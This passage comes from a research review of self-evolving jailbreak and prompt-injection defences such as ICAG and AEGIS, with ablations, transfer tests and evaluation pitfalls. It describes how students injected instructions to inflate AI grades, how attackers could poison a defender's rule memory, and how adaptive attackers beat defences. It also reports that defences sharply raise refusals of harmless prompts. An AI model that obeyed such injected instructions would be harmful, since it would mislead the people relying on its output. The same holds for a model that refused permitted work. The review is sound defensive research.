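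These tests may miss a benefit of the contest. Practice against a changing attacker should help most against another changing attacker, but most of the ten attacks are fixed recipes. The earlier version of the paper lists as limitations its reliance on a fairly static adversary and on the quality and variety of the starting prompts.

Separating the effect of an adapting attacker from that of repeated revision would require a second run in which the defender revises its prompt ten times against the same starting attacks. The ICAG paper has no such run, although Liu, Hsu and colleagues later included a static attacker in their tests of AEGIS. In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which updates the weights of both sides, a defender did better on every reported measure when the attacker evolved than when it stayed fixed. The fixed attacker still wrote new tasks throughout, so new attacks alone can't explain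 the difference.

*EvoDefense* (2026) provides somewhat better evidence on the effect of repeated rounds, in a defence that treats the target as a black box. On Llama 3 8B, PAIR's success rate fell from 5.9% after one round to 2.8% after two, and on Qwen-7B-chat from 8.1% to 2.8%. Running five or ten rounds brought smaller further gains on most models. The second round clearly helped, but the results do not show whether this was because the attacks had changed or because the defender had another chance to revise.

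### Changing the parts

The appendix tests five variants of ICAG after five rounds. Two simplify the defender, one by leaving out the comparison with a less harmful prompt and the other by replacing insight extraction with a plain summary. A third gives the defender Self Reminder's instructions in place of its own. The last two replace GPT-3.5 with Llama 3 8B, one as the attacker and the other as the defender. The table shows average attack success over the ten attacks. It omits Llama 3 as a target because attack success against it stayed below 0.2% with every variant.

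| Version | GPT-3.5 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ICAG | 0.73% | 55.96% | 51.81% |
| No less harmful comparison | 0.46% | 60.40% | 54.70% |
| Summary instead of insights | 0.83% | 61.98% | 51.07% |
| Self Reminder's instructions | 20.21% | 64.26% | 58.60% |
| Llama 3 as attacker | 2.75% | 56.78% | 57.11% |
| Llama 3 as defender | 2.11% | 63.67% | 56.49% |

The instructions given to the defender matter most. Using Self Reminder's instructions made the results worse on all three targets, by 7 to 19 points. The two simpler changes each slightly lowered the attack success rate on one target, and the largest increase from either was six points, on Mistral.

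Switching the attacker to Llama 3 raised the rate by five points on Vicuna but changed it by less than one point on Mistral. The Vicuna result is the best evidence in the appendix that the quality of the attacks matters. No variant removes the attacker, so the ablations don't test the paper's central claim.

Comparing these results with iteration 0 gives another reason for doubt. The complete system was at 57.32% on Mistral before the contest began, and four of the five variants finished above that after five rounds. On Vicuna, three of the five finished above the complete system's starting level of 55.67%. In these runs, the harm from swapping a component therefore outweighed the benefit of five rounds of contest. The table doesn't show how much identical runs vary, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

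### Moving the prompt to another model

Zhou and colleagues tested every finished prompt on all four targets. They report that using a prompt evolved on a different model raised attack success by 2.86 points on average. On Vicuna, prompts evolved on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 did almost as well as Vicuna's own, with attack success rates of 52.1% and 52.0% compared with 51.8%. On Mistral, prompts evolved on other models were three to five points worse than Mistral's own.

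GPT-3.5 had a serious failure that doesn't show in the average. Attacks on it succeeded 0.7% of the time with its own prompt, 1.2% with Llama 3's, 6.8% with Mistral's and 12.1% with Vicuna's. Nearly all of the increase came from Combination 2, whose AdvBench form succeeded 1.7% of the time with GPT-3.5's own prompt, 51.7% with Mistral's and 83.5% with Vicuna's. Combination 2 also explains the high figure for Self Reminder's instructions in the ablation, since it succeeded against them about nine times in ten and the other attacks seldom did.

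Judging by the published examples, the two prompts that stopped Combination 2 on GPT-3.5 are also the short ones. Vicuna's list has a rule about prompts with unusual or excessive instructions, which should apply to this attack, but it is the last of 22 and may have had less influence among so many others. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* found that adding every stored rule to the prompt weakened a defence, which fits this explanation, though the wording of the rules could matter just as much. Either way, an operator who copies a prompt to a new model should check the result for each attack, because one attack can still work most of the time even when the average looks good.

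### The cost to harmless requests

ICAG raised GPT-3.5's over-refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts from 32.5% to 55.0%, even though the defender had used 50 other XSTest prompts to correct itself during the game.

The earlier version of the paper, which used five rounds and describes no such correction, reports a similar rise on GPT-3.5, from 20.5% to 42.0%. The two versions differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that the correction had little effect. In the earlier version, the drawback also varied between targets.

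| Defence (earlier version) | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 30.5% | 15.5% | 15.0% |
| Goal Prioritization | 47.0% | 86.0% | 31.0% | 33.0% |
| Self Reminder | 81.0% | 93.0% | 37.0% | 70.5% |
| ICD | 83.0% | 99.0% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| ICAG | 42.0% | 84.0% | 35.5% | 62.5% |

ICAG had the lowest over-refusal rate of the defences here on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but all of them made the models refuse many harmless prompts. On Vicuna, ICAG cut the success rate of the unmodified jailbreaks from 48.5% to 30.7% and raised over-refusal by 47.5 points. A defence could help Llama 2 even less, because no attack succeeded against it more than 1.3% of the time without one, yet ICAG made it refuse 84% of the harmless prompts.

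Zhou and colleagues also measured accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. MMLU can show whether a long system prompt damages general ability, but it is a poor test of over-refusal because few exam questions sound like requests for help with a crime.

### Old models and no replication

The four targets, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B, Mistral and Vicuna, date from 2024 or earlier, and several newer models resist some of the same attacks without an added defence. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 for their resistance to jailbreaks. The four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored 97 against PAIR and 99.7 on a set called Jailbroken, which shares its name with the paper that introduced Combination 2. Repeating ICAG's test on that model would probably give results like those for Llama 3, with hardly any attacks left to stop. Other newer models vary widely in their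 resistance to PAIR, with scores of 96 for Claude 4.5, 75 for GPT-5, 38 for Grok 4.1 and 20 for Gemini 3.

No published work appears to replicate ICAG on a model from 2025 or 2026. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes ICAG and notes that it is unclear how to transfer jailbreak defences built for chatbots to agents that use tools. Le and colleagues compared SED with four other defences, but not with ICAG.

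The nearest recent evidence, on a simpler defender, comes from *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, which included two baselines that resemble parts of ICAG. One was a fixed safety prompt. The other, based on Self Reminder, had the model write reflections on its earlier replies and added them to later prompts, much as ICAG's defender does, but without ICAG's attacker. Averaged over four jailbreak methods, attack success on Gemini 3 Flash was 17.4% without a defence, 15.7% with the fixed prompt and 5.9% with the reflections. On the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 32.3%, 30.4% and 25.2%.

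Like the 2024 tables, these results show that rules written in response to real failures can help a good deal without any contest, and that they help a stronger model more than a weak one. The results also suggest that ICAG's first prompt did more than remind the target to be safe, since a general reminder achieved very little on either model. But reflection was not reliable. It raised the attack success rate against Gemini from 5.1% to 8.0% for one of the four attack methods, which hides requests in code.

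A useful replication would need a current model that still fails often enough to show a difference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a candidate. Le and colleagues tested it without a defence on a fixed set of adversarial prompts, including some made with GCG and PAIR, and the prompts succeeded 25.6% of the time. Running ICAG on it several times with the attacker, and several times with only the 80 starting prompts, would show whether competing against an attacker improves the defence.

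## A complete run that evolves a detection prompt

AEGIS, the system of Liu, Hsu and colleagues, evolves a separate prompt that checks a text for injected instructions, whereas ICAG rewrites the target's own instructions. The target in AEGIS is an automatic grader, and some of the essays it reads contain instructions to award a higher mark. The defender's prompt has a model read the same material and say whether it contains an injection. AEGIS gives the defender separate feedback on missed attacks and false alarms.

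### The students' attacks

The essays in the final test came from a 2024 course on generative AI at National Taiwan University, which had 1,028 students. *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 graded six of the assignments. The teachers gave students the grading prompt and enough free access to test a submission about 80 times. They did not forbid manipulation, and 47% of the students tried it.

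Some students added new marking criteria. One submission contained a second, very easy task with correct answers and an instruction for the grader to report the higher of the two marks. It scored 10 out of 10 in all 20 test gradings. Another submission consistently scored 94 out of 10 because the scoring program copied whatever number followed a fixed phrase.

The teachers revised the grading prompts in later assignments, but students still found the grader easy to manipulate. A separate check, in which GPT-4 read each submission to one assignment along with its evaluation and the marking criteria, was more promising. It flagged attacks by about 44% of the students. The same percentage admitted to trying, but they may not be the same students. Liu, Hsu and colleagues adapted this check into the hand-written detection prompt that AEGIS is compared against.

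### Textual gradients as an algorithm

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, introduced textual gradients with an algorithm called ProTeGi, which repeats four steps:

1. Run the current prompt on a batch of labelled examples and collect the mistakes.
2. Show a model four mistakes at a time and ask for four reasons why the prompt might have caused them. These reasons are the textual gradients.
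3. Have the model rewrite the prompt to address each reason, then paraphrase each rewrite twice.
4. Score a sample of the new prompts on labelled examples and carry the best four forward.

The last step, selection, is necessary because the criticism is often poor. In the jailbreak-detection task, one missed example asked about methods of child abuse. The model criticised the prompt for focusing too narrowly on jailbreaks, and the rewritten prompt asked it to detect messages about child abuse instead. A prompt like that scores badly on the other examples, so the selection step can discard it.

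Carrying four prompts forward gave an F1 score of 0.85 on jailbreak detection, compared with 0.82 for following one prompt at a time and 0.80 for choosing from a single large batch. Scores on test data peaked after about three steps. *TextGrad* (2024) extends the method to code and other kinds of text. Its instructions to the rewriting model include a warning that the feedback may be noisy.

The comparison with gradients is loose. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, deliberately put wrong answers into the feedback on three reasoning tasks. A numerical gradient computed from wrong answers should make a model worse, but accuracy did not fall significantly. They think the rewriting mostly adds general advice on how to approach a task, and that any single mistake contributes little.

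Their other experiments suggest that much of the benefit comes from trying several prompts. On a logic task, generating and testing five candidates per step worked better than accepting every rewrite untested, while testing a single candidate made no clear difference. AEGIS also tries many prompts and keeps the best, so an improvement is weak evidence that its criticism was correct.

### The two loops

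In AEGIS, the attacker and defender take turns in an outer loop, and an inner loop improves whichever side's turn it is. The attacker goes first. AEGIS tests the attacker's injections against the current detection prompt, revises them over up to eight inner steps, and keeps the best version. The defender then has up to eight steps to respond to the new attacks. The main experiment used GPT-4.1-mini and ran eight outer iterations, each with one turn per side. A full run can therefore involve up to 128 inner steps, each with many model calls.

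An inner step works as follows.

1. AEGIS selects the cases on which the current prompt did badly and describes them in a single text.
2. It adds earlier criticism of related prompts from a store called the gradient buffer.
3. A model reads the prompt and this text, and writes a new criticism.
4. A model rewrites the prompt in light of the criticism.
5. AEGIS scores the new version, and it competes with the others to be the best of the turn.

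Collecting only mistakes seems to be the right choice. In *STEVE* (2026), a study of unstable prompt optimisation, one round of feedback on failed cases improved accuracy, while feedback on correctly handled cases sharply reduced it.

The gradient buffer records earlier problems for the rewriting model. Suppose the defender once flagged an honest essay for praising its own argument, and a rewrite fixed this. Several steps later, a missed attack might prompt a new rule against self-praise. The earlier criticism, still in the buffer, gives the model a reason to make that rule narrower.

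Separate feedback on missed attacks and false alarms matters because a missed attack is a reason to broaden the prompt, while a false alarm is a reason to narrow it. The attacker likewise gets feedback on both whether its injections succeed and how much they raise the mark.

### Scoring the two sides

At the published settings, the two measures on each side have equal weight:

$$A=0.5\,\mathrm{ASR}+0.5\,\Delta S_{\mathrm{rel}}\qquad\qquad D=0.5\,\mathrm{TPR}+0.5\,\mathrm{TNR}$$

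*A* is the attacker's score. Δ*S*ᵣₑₗ is the relative rise in the mark, which reached 1.00 for the strongest attacks. *D* is the defender's score. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of injected essays that the defender detects. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of clean essays that it clears.

Suppose an injection has an ASR of 0.80 but raises marks by only 0.40, so *A* is 0.60. A more forceful version has an ASR of 0.70 and raises marks by 0.80. Its *A* is 0.75, so it replaces the first even though it succeeds less often.

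Now suppose the defender faces ten injected and ten clean essays. Its current prompt detects six of the injections and clears nine of the clean essays, so *D* is 0.75. One rewrite flags anything doubtful. It detects nine but clears only five, so AEGIS rejects it with a score of 0.70. Another rewrite describes conditional instructions more precisely. It detects eight and clears eight, which raises the score to 0.80, and AEGIS keeps it because the two extra detections outweigh the extra false alarm.

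These small numbers are realistic, since AEGIS had only ten validation essays. If each counts once, a single essay changes a rate by ten percentage points, so a candidate can easily win by luck.

### What eight iterations achieved

The table shows how each side did in tests outside the loop. Liu, Hsu and colleagues tested the evolved detection prompts on the 143 injected and 100 clean student essays, and they tested the attacks against the hand-written detection prompt.

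| Iteration | Injected essays detected | Clean essays cleared | Attacks: ASR | Attacks: rise in mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The defender's gain from 0.08 to 0.84 is large partly because it started with a poor prompt. That prompt told it to look for content unrelated to the task, and an instruction about marks is not obviously off-topic in a grading task. The hand-written prompt is a fairer comparison. It detected 0.64 of the injected essays and cleared 0.91 of the clean ones, so the final AEGIS prompt caught about 29 more attacks and raised about three more false alarms. On the same two measures, the Llama Guard filter scored 0.61 and 0.81, and a detector that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability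 scored 0.54 and 0.73.

Most of the gain came early, as it did in ICAG. The first iteration added 60 of the 76 points gained in detection. After it, AEGIS detected 68% of the injections and cleared 91% of the clean essays, slightly better than the hand-written prompt. From the second iteration to the eighth, detection rose by another nine points with no increase in false alarms.

The prompts' wording helps explain both parts of the rise. By iteration 4, the example in the paper's appendix mentions real tactics such as subtle, conditional and positively framed instructions. By iteration 8, it also covers appeals to notice only an essay's strengths, and it applies to text anywhere in the input. Both versions tell the model to report an injection if it is unsure, which catches more attacks but also flags more honest students.

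Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many students cheat. The formula for *D* weights detection and clearance equally, but when most students are honest, there are more opportunities for false alarms than for detections. The table below applies the measured rates to 1,000 essays, first with 44% from attackers, the share Chiang and colleagues found in one assignment, and then with 5%.

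| Detection prompt | 44% inject: caught | 44% inject: falsely flagged | 5% inject: caught | 5% inject: falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 282 | 50 | 32 | 86 |
| AEGIS, iteration 8 | 370 | 67 | 42 | 114 |

At a 44% attack rate, the evolved prompt catches 88 more attackers and raises 17 more false alarms, and most of the students it flags are attackers. If the rate is 5%, it catches only ten more attackers and raises 28 more false alarms, and nearly three-quarters of the students it flags are innocent. An operator who expects few attacks should therefore give TNR more weight during the search. The number of extra false alarms is uncertain because the three-point difference in TNR was measured on only 100 clean essays.

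The attacker's ASR was already 0.97 at iteration 0, when its injections raised marks by almost nothing. This makes sense if success means getting past the detection prompt, since a harmless remark would pass easily. The rise in marks from 0.01 to 1.00 is therefore a better sign of the attacker's improvement than its ASR.

This is a large improvement, but against attacks that never changed. The hand-written prompt caught most of the students' injections and, on this reading, none of the final evolved ones, so the defender's 0.84 comes from a much easier test than the evolved attacks. These results do not show how the final detection prompt would do against the final attacker. Finding that out would require testing the successive versions of each side against one another.

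### Moving the prompt to another model

Liu, Hsu and colleagues gave the final prompt, unchanged, to three other models. They also ran the whole contest separately on several models for four iterations. Each cell gives the share of injected essays detected, then the share of clean essays cleared.

| Model running the detector | Final prompt evolved on GPT-4.1-mini | Prompt evolved on the same model, iteration 4 |
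|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.84 / 0.89 | 0.78 / 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.98 / 0.92 | not run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.39 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.15 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 0.94 |

The prompt worked better on Gemini 2.5 Flash than on the model that produced it. But Gemini already detected 0.62 of the injections with the weak starting prompt and 0.91 after one iteration, so much of its success came from the model itself. Its false alarms were also erratic. It cleared only 0.51 of the clean essays with the prompt from iteration 2, and 0.73 with the one from iteration 7. An operator who copied the wrong version would have accused half of the honest students. (The paper labels the model Gemini 2.0 Flash when it reports clearance, presumably by mistake.)

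With the borrowed prompt, Flash-Lite and nano missed most attacks and almost never raised a false alarm. Flash-Lite's problem was largely a poor match between prompt and model, since its own contest produced a prompt that detected 89% of attacks, though with many more false alarms. Nano still missed two-thirds of attacks after its own contest, so it may be too weak for the task. The paper's caption attributes the prompts in these separate runs to GPT-4.1-mini, but its text and the very different results indicate that each model evolved its own.

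Choosing the final prompt by testing candidates on several models might reduce this problem. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) did this for an attack that plants false memories in an assistant. A critic model explained the failures, an attacker model rewrote the injection, and the final version was chosen by how well each candidate worked on assistants outside the search. A defender could choose its prompt the same way, provided the test also counts false alarms.

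### Changing the parts

Without the gradient buffer, AEGIS improved more slowly and detected about 5% fewer attacks. Giving each side only one kind of feedback lowered the defender's final performance by over 10%.

In the second result, the defender learned only from missed attacks, yet its detection rate fell and its clearance rate stayed near 0.9. This is surprising because such feedback should increase both detections and false alarms. The detection rate probably fell because the attacker in this ablation learned only from its ASR, which began at 0.97 and left little room for improvement, so the defender learned from weak attacks. If both changes were made in the same run, as the description suggests, the result does not isolate the value of feedback on false alarms.

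The most important ablation trained one side while the other stayed fixed. A defender that faced a fixed set of attacks adapted to those attacks and did worse on the student essays than one whose opponent kept changing. ICAG has no such comparison, so this is better evidence than ICAG's results that training the two sides against each other helps.

Liu, Hsu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the prompt overfitting to the known attacks. Other work on fixed data gives mixed support. *STEVE* found that many rounds on the same hard cases eventually made a prompt worse. Melcer and colleagues ran 100 steps on 30 examples and found no overfitting, but accuracy stopped improving after the first pass. A simpler possible explanation is that once a defender detects every attack in a fixed set, it has no missed attacks left to learn from.

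Under all of these explanations, a supply of new attacks helps the defender, but the attacker doesn't have to respond to the defender. A better control would give the defender just as many new attacks, from an attacker that improves only against the original detection prompt. If the defender then did as well as in the full contest, variety would explain the gain. If it did worse, the attacker's response to each new defence would matter.

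The search also never moves the detection prompt, which comes after the essay, as its reference to the preceding text shows. *Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on newer graders, compared protective instructions in different positions on the small model Qwen3-4B. An instruction before the student's answer reduced the model's attention to the injection by 54.5%, while two placed after the answer reduced it by about 28% and 32%. Attention is only an indirect measure of safety, and those instructions protected the grader instead of running a separate detector. Still, AEGIS could easily vary the prompt's position.

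### One task and one kind of attack

The AEGIS results all come from essay grading, and the test attacks came from students in one course. Li and colleagues show how much a detector's performance can change even within grading. They tested 30 questions in four subjects on five graders, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time on average. One attack used hand-written instructions, another refined an injection with PAIR, and a third filled the answer with made-up examples of essays receiving full marks.

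The detector OSS-Guard caught 95.8% of the hand-written attacks, but only 6.5% of those from PAIR and 3.3% of those built from invented examples. PIGuard, a model trained to detect injections, caught 93.9%, 88.0% and 78.1% respectively. The AEGIS prompt looks for instructions, suggestions and biased wording. It might miss an attack made only of examples, because such an attack need not contain a request.

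The false-alarm rate also does not carry over easily to another task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested injection detectors for tool-using agents and found that false alarms on ordinary prose did not predict false alarms on tool output. Tool output can legitimately contain instructions, such as the steps in a manual, so a prompt that treats any doubtful instruction as an attack could stop an agent from doing its work. Before using an evolved detector on an agent, an operator would need to run it on that agent's normal inputs and count the tasks it blocks.

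## How the rounds go wrong and how to test the result

A contest usually produces one number per round, the share of the current attacker's attempts that beat the current defender. This share can fall because the defence improved, because the attacker stopped finding new attacks, or because the judge missed some successful attacks. Telling these causes apart requires further tests during and after the run.

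### Every attacker against every defender

The most informative test during a run is to save a copy of each side every few rounds and run every saved attacker against every saved defender. *AgentSafeEvo* did this with an attacker that writes tasks for a tool-using agent and a defender that tries to complete them safely. Both were 8-billion-parameter models trained by weight updates. The table gives attack success rates on 100 starting points held out from training.

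| | Defender before the contest | Final defender |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker before the contest | 55.81% | below 49.82% |
| Final attacker | 92.59% | 49.82% |

The upper right cell is a bound, which follows from the paper's finding that later attackers did better against every defender.

Each column holds the defender fixed, and the left column shows that the attacker gained 37 points. Each row holds the attacker fixed, and the bottom row shows that the defender cut the success rate by 43 points. Both sides improved a great deal, though the final attacker still won about half the time. A round-by-round log would hide these gains because it would record only the diagonal, where the success rate fell from 55.81% to 49.82%.

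Such a table also reveals overfitting to the current opponent, because an overfitted defender does well against the attacker it has just faced and worse against the others. *AgentSafeEvo*'s later defenders did better against every saved attacker, so they pass this test. On Agent-SafetyBench, a public benchmark, the attack success rate was 49.1% for the original model, 31.0% after training against a fixed attacker and 22.9% after training against an evolving one. The higher rate after training against a fixed attacker is what we would expect if the defender overfitted to that attacker.

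Attackers can also overfit by exploiting the quirks of one target. The evolved attacker in *AgentSafeEvo* raised the success rate from 43.7% to 80.7% on Llama 3.3 70B and from 12.3% to 22.5% on GPT-5, neither of which was used in the rounds, so much of what it learned was not specific to the defender it evolved against. Versions saved from one run may still share a blind spot, so the table should include at least one attacker from outside that run.

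Cycling is harder to notice. Suppose the attacker presents its requests as fiction until the defender adds a rule against that. The attacker switches to encoded text, and the defender rewrites its prompt around encoding and drops the rule about fiction. The attacker then goes back to fiction. Each side keeps beating the other's last move, while the logged success rate stays steady. In the full table, an old attacker would beat the newest defender more often than it beat an earlier one.

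ICAG's defender can lose earlier defenses because it can edit and delete its rules in every round. A defender that mostly adds rules is less at risk, although a rule that the system never retrieves has no effect. Neither ICAG nor AEGIS includes a table testing every saved attacker against every saved defender, so it is unknown whether their rounds cycled. With eight saved versions of each side, such a table needs 64 pairings. A quicker check is to rerun all the old successful attacks on each new defender.

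### Attackers that lose their variety

An attacker can keep winning while it writes more and more similar attacks, and the defender then learns to stop only those. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this with a ratio called attack diversity retention:

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

Here *d_b(u)* is the average difference in meaning between the attacks written for goal *b* after *u* updates. A ratio of 1 means the attacks are as varied as they were before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of that variety.

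In three runs, each with 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, the ratio ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, while the success rate in training rose from about 4% to 40%. Two of the attackers first became more varied, with ratios as high as 1.41 and 1.66. A single early check would have missed the loss of variety, because none of the attackers met the study's criterion for it at the checks after four and eight rounds.

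A follow-up paper, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause. By the last four of 24 updates, 83% to 88% of the attacks began with the same four words. The share was 80% to 92% when the defender never changed. Attacks that began differently still worked about half the time, so the attacker had largely stopped exploring weaknesses it could still exploit.

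Two common measures would have missed this narrowing. By the end, the attackers succeeded on every test goal within eight attempts against the untrained defender, so the success rate looked perfect. The overlap in three-word phrases between attacks, which is a check for copied text, hardly changed. Counting the attacks' openings or measuring their differences in meaning revealed the narrowing.

A defender that keeps changing may delay the loss. After 12 updates, the ratio was 0.89 with a changing defender and 0.50 with a fixed one, but after 24 they were almost equal, at 0.55 and 0.52. Tava ran each version only once, and the two runs had already diverged before the first defender update, so part of the early gap is due to chance.

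These attackers learned through weight updates and were rewarded only for success. Each update could make successful texts more likely, whereas a prompted attacker's weights do not change. The size and speed of the loss therefore do not carry over to prompting.

Two other findings probably do carry over, because they concern which attacks work rather than how the attacker learns. Attacks closest in meaning to an earlier success worked 13 to 14 percentage points more often than the rest, even against the fixed defender. The successful attacks were also less varied than the full set in all 72 updates of the earlier runs. An attacker that copies successes into its prompt therefore starts from a narrower set, and it succeeds more often by staying close to that set. FLIRT's prompted attacker did repeat itself heavily in some runs. Prompted attackers are easier to fix, though, because an operator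 can read the examples, replace them, or score them for variety.

### Saturated scores

A contest also stalls when almost every attack fails, as in ICAG's game against Llama 2. It stalls too when every attack succeeds, because the results don't show which of the attacker's ideas matter. The sign of a stall is a round that gives the losing side no new failures to learn from.

A low attack success rate can reflect a weak attack instead of a safe model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 Mini on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions. The benchmark's fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time without a defence, so it could not have shown any benefit from adding one. An attacker that revised its injections succeeded in 75% of the same scenarios. When the undefended rate is near zero, testers need a stronger attack before they can draw any conclusion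 about a defence.

### Prompts that swell with case notes

A defender that writes a note after each failure can end up with a list of old cases instead of general rules. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) observed this outside security in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, using hard command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark. They gave GEPA, a method that rewrites prompts by reflecting on failures, 200 rollouts to improve a GPT-5.5 agent's system prompt on 12 tasks. They then added ten tasks, tested the improved prompt unchanged on all 22, and gave GEPA another 200 rollouts.

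The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, then to 195. The first expansion added three notes named after individual tasks, with exact file paths and error messages, and the second added two more. One note told the agent to read the script that would check its work.

On the original 12 tasks, optimising the prompt with GEPA raised the pass rate from 62.5% to 70.8%. With ten new tasks added, the optimised prompt scored 54.5% overall, slightly below the starting prompt's 56.8%. These figures imply that it passed 35% of the attempts at the new tasks, compared with 50% for the starting prompt. Its score on all 22 tasks reached 72.7% only after GEPA was run on the new tasks as well.

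These differences come from only a few attempts. The agent tried each task twice, so the gain on the original tasks is two attempts out of 24 and the loss on the new ones is three out of 20. The notes are better evidence of overfitting than the scores, since advice about one task's file paths is unlikely to help with another.

Wang and colleagues propose rejecting any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. Their optimiser, RELAI-VCL, applies this check during the search and scored 79.2%, 72.7% and 77.3% at the same three stages. It is their own company's method, and it could edit tools and code as well as the prompt, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the check. A defender can still adopt the idea with little effort, by rejecting any new rule that lets an old attack through or blocks a harmless request that the system used to answer.

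### Poisoned memory

A defender with a policy memory learns from text that attackers wrote, so they can influence its rules. An attacker could send many harmless requests that look like attacks, so that the defender writes a rule that blocks honest users. An attacker could also hide an instruction in a document, hoping that the model summarising the failure copies it into a rule. The untrusted instruction would then be in the system prompt.

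*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 683 papers, treats such a move as a change of authority. A system may be allowed to store a text but not to obey it. Memory can also go wrong without an attacker, as SED's did when its judge raised false alarms. In some tests, experience from benign tasks made web agents and embodied agents less safe.

The attackers in the tests of SED and Membrane tried to get past the memory, not corrupt it, so the results provide little evidence of how well either system resists deliberate poisoning. Corruption is hard to detect because a bad entry can go unused for many sessions. The attack success rate shows whether the system stopped an attack, but not whether the bad entry is still in memory.

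Chen and colleagues argue for testing again after learning resumes, to see whether the bad behaviour returns. This requires a record of which episode produced each rule. Deleting one entry may not be enough in a system such as SED, which merges related policies, because the bad lesson may survive in a more general rule. The survey found little evidence on how to repair rules that inherit a bad lesson in this way.

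### Why a flat rate does not prove equilibrium

When the success rate levels off, it is tempting to conclude that the contest has reached equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own text. For an attacker *a* and a defender *d*, the distance from equilibrium is

$$\mathrm{gap}(a,d)=\max_{a'}\ \mathrm{ASR}(a',d)\;-\;\min_{d'}\ \mathrm{ASR}(a,d')$$

where *a′* ranges over all possible attackers and *d′* over all defences that remain useful enough. The gap is zero only at equilibrium. A run can try only a few rewrites on each side, so its estimate of the maximum is too low and its estimate of the minimum too high. The contest therefore looks closer to equilibrium than it is.

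A flat attack success rate across rounds can result from cycling, equal progress on both sides, or an attacker model that produces no new attacks. There may be no equilibrium in which each side uses a single prompt, just as no single move is safe in rock-paper-scissors, so each side may have to vary its strategy at random.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* (2026) gives a reason to expect that untried attacks remain. It models an attacker who hides a harmful purpose by combining skills such as role-play, metaphor and fiction, and finds that the attacker has an inherent advantage because they can often create more combinations than a defender can realistically monitor. For illustration, an attacker with 20 skills who uses up to three at once has 1,350 combinations, not counting differences in wording. Ten rounds of 80 attacks would cover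 at most 800 of them.

Even a true equilibrium may not be safe. Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that every reply is safe at equilibrium, but their proof assumes that the defender can always refuse, and a defender that must stay useful is less free to do so. The game-theoretic paper also derives a provably optimal defence, but attacks may still succeed against it, because "optimal" means only that no other defence does better within the paper's model.

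### Stopping when the judge says yes

Attack results can also mislead when the same judge both stops the search and scores it. In the evolutionary attacker REPRO, Qwen3-8B does both. The reported success rate of 100% therefore means that, for every goal, the search eventually found a reply that Qwen3-8B accepted. It does not measure the success rate for a fixed number of attempts.

Under this rule, a search can still succeed after the judge wrongly rejects a reply, but if the judge wrongly accepts one, the search ends and the goal counts as solved. REPRO's median and mean numbers of queries per goal are 24 and 161. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false success is 21% after 24 failed replies and 80% after 161. A judge that seems accurate on single replies can therefore produce many false successes when searches are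 long.

Alotaibi and Ahmed recognise this problem and had GPT-4 and a Mistral model rescore 365 replies. They conclude that Qwen3-8B was the strictest of the three, but their published counts suggest it was the most lenient. If 1 stands for a successful attack, as their table specifies, Qwen3-8B counted 237 successes, Mistral 223 and GPT-4 189. They also designed the sample to be about 70% positive, which is more consistent with the table than with their conclusion. If the table is right, GPT-4 rejected 54 (23%) of the 237 replies that Qwen3-8B counted as successes.

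In a second, more favourable check, the successful attacks on two benchmarks all passed again under those benchmarks' own grading instructions, although the check did not use the benchmarks' designated judge models. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that a sample of the solved goals still needs to be checked with human labels and a judge that was not used in the search.

The comparison with other attacks has similar limits. REPRO sometimes used thousands of queries on a goal, while PAIR works with about 20, and the figures for the other attacks come from papers that used different judges and model versions. REPRO also reuses strategies and successful attacks from earlier targets on later ones, so the results for its 36 targets are not independent. A plot of success rate against number of queries, scored by an outside judge, would be more informative than the final 100% success rate.

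### Attacking the frozen defence

After the last round, the tester freezes every prompt, rule and memory entry, then runs a final test of the defence against an attacker that took no part in the rounds, has a description of how the defence works and can revise its attacks many times.

Nasr and colleagues did this to 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success in their original papers. For the AgentDojo tests, their automatic attacker was Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted without changing its weights. It was given earlier attempts with their scores and the target's responses, and wrote new ones. An evolutionary program chose which attempts to build on, and the attack could use up to 800 queries per scenario. The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack with this adaptive one.

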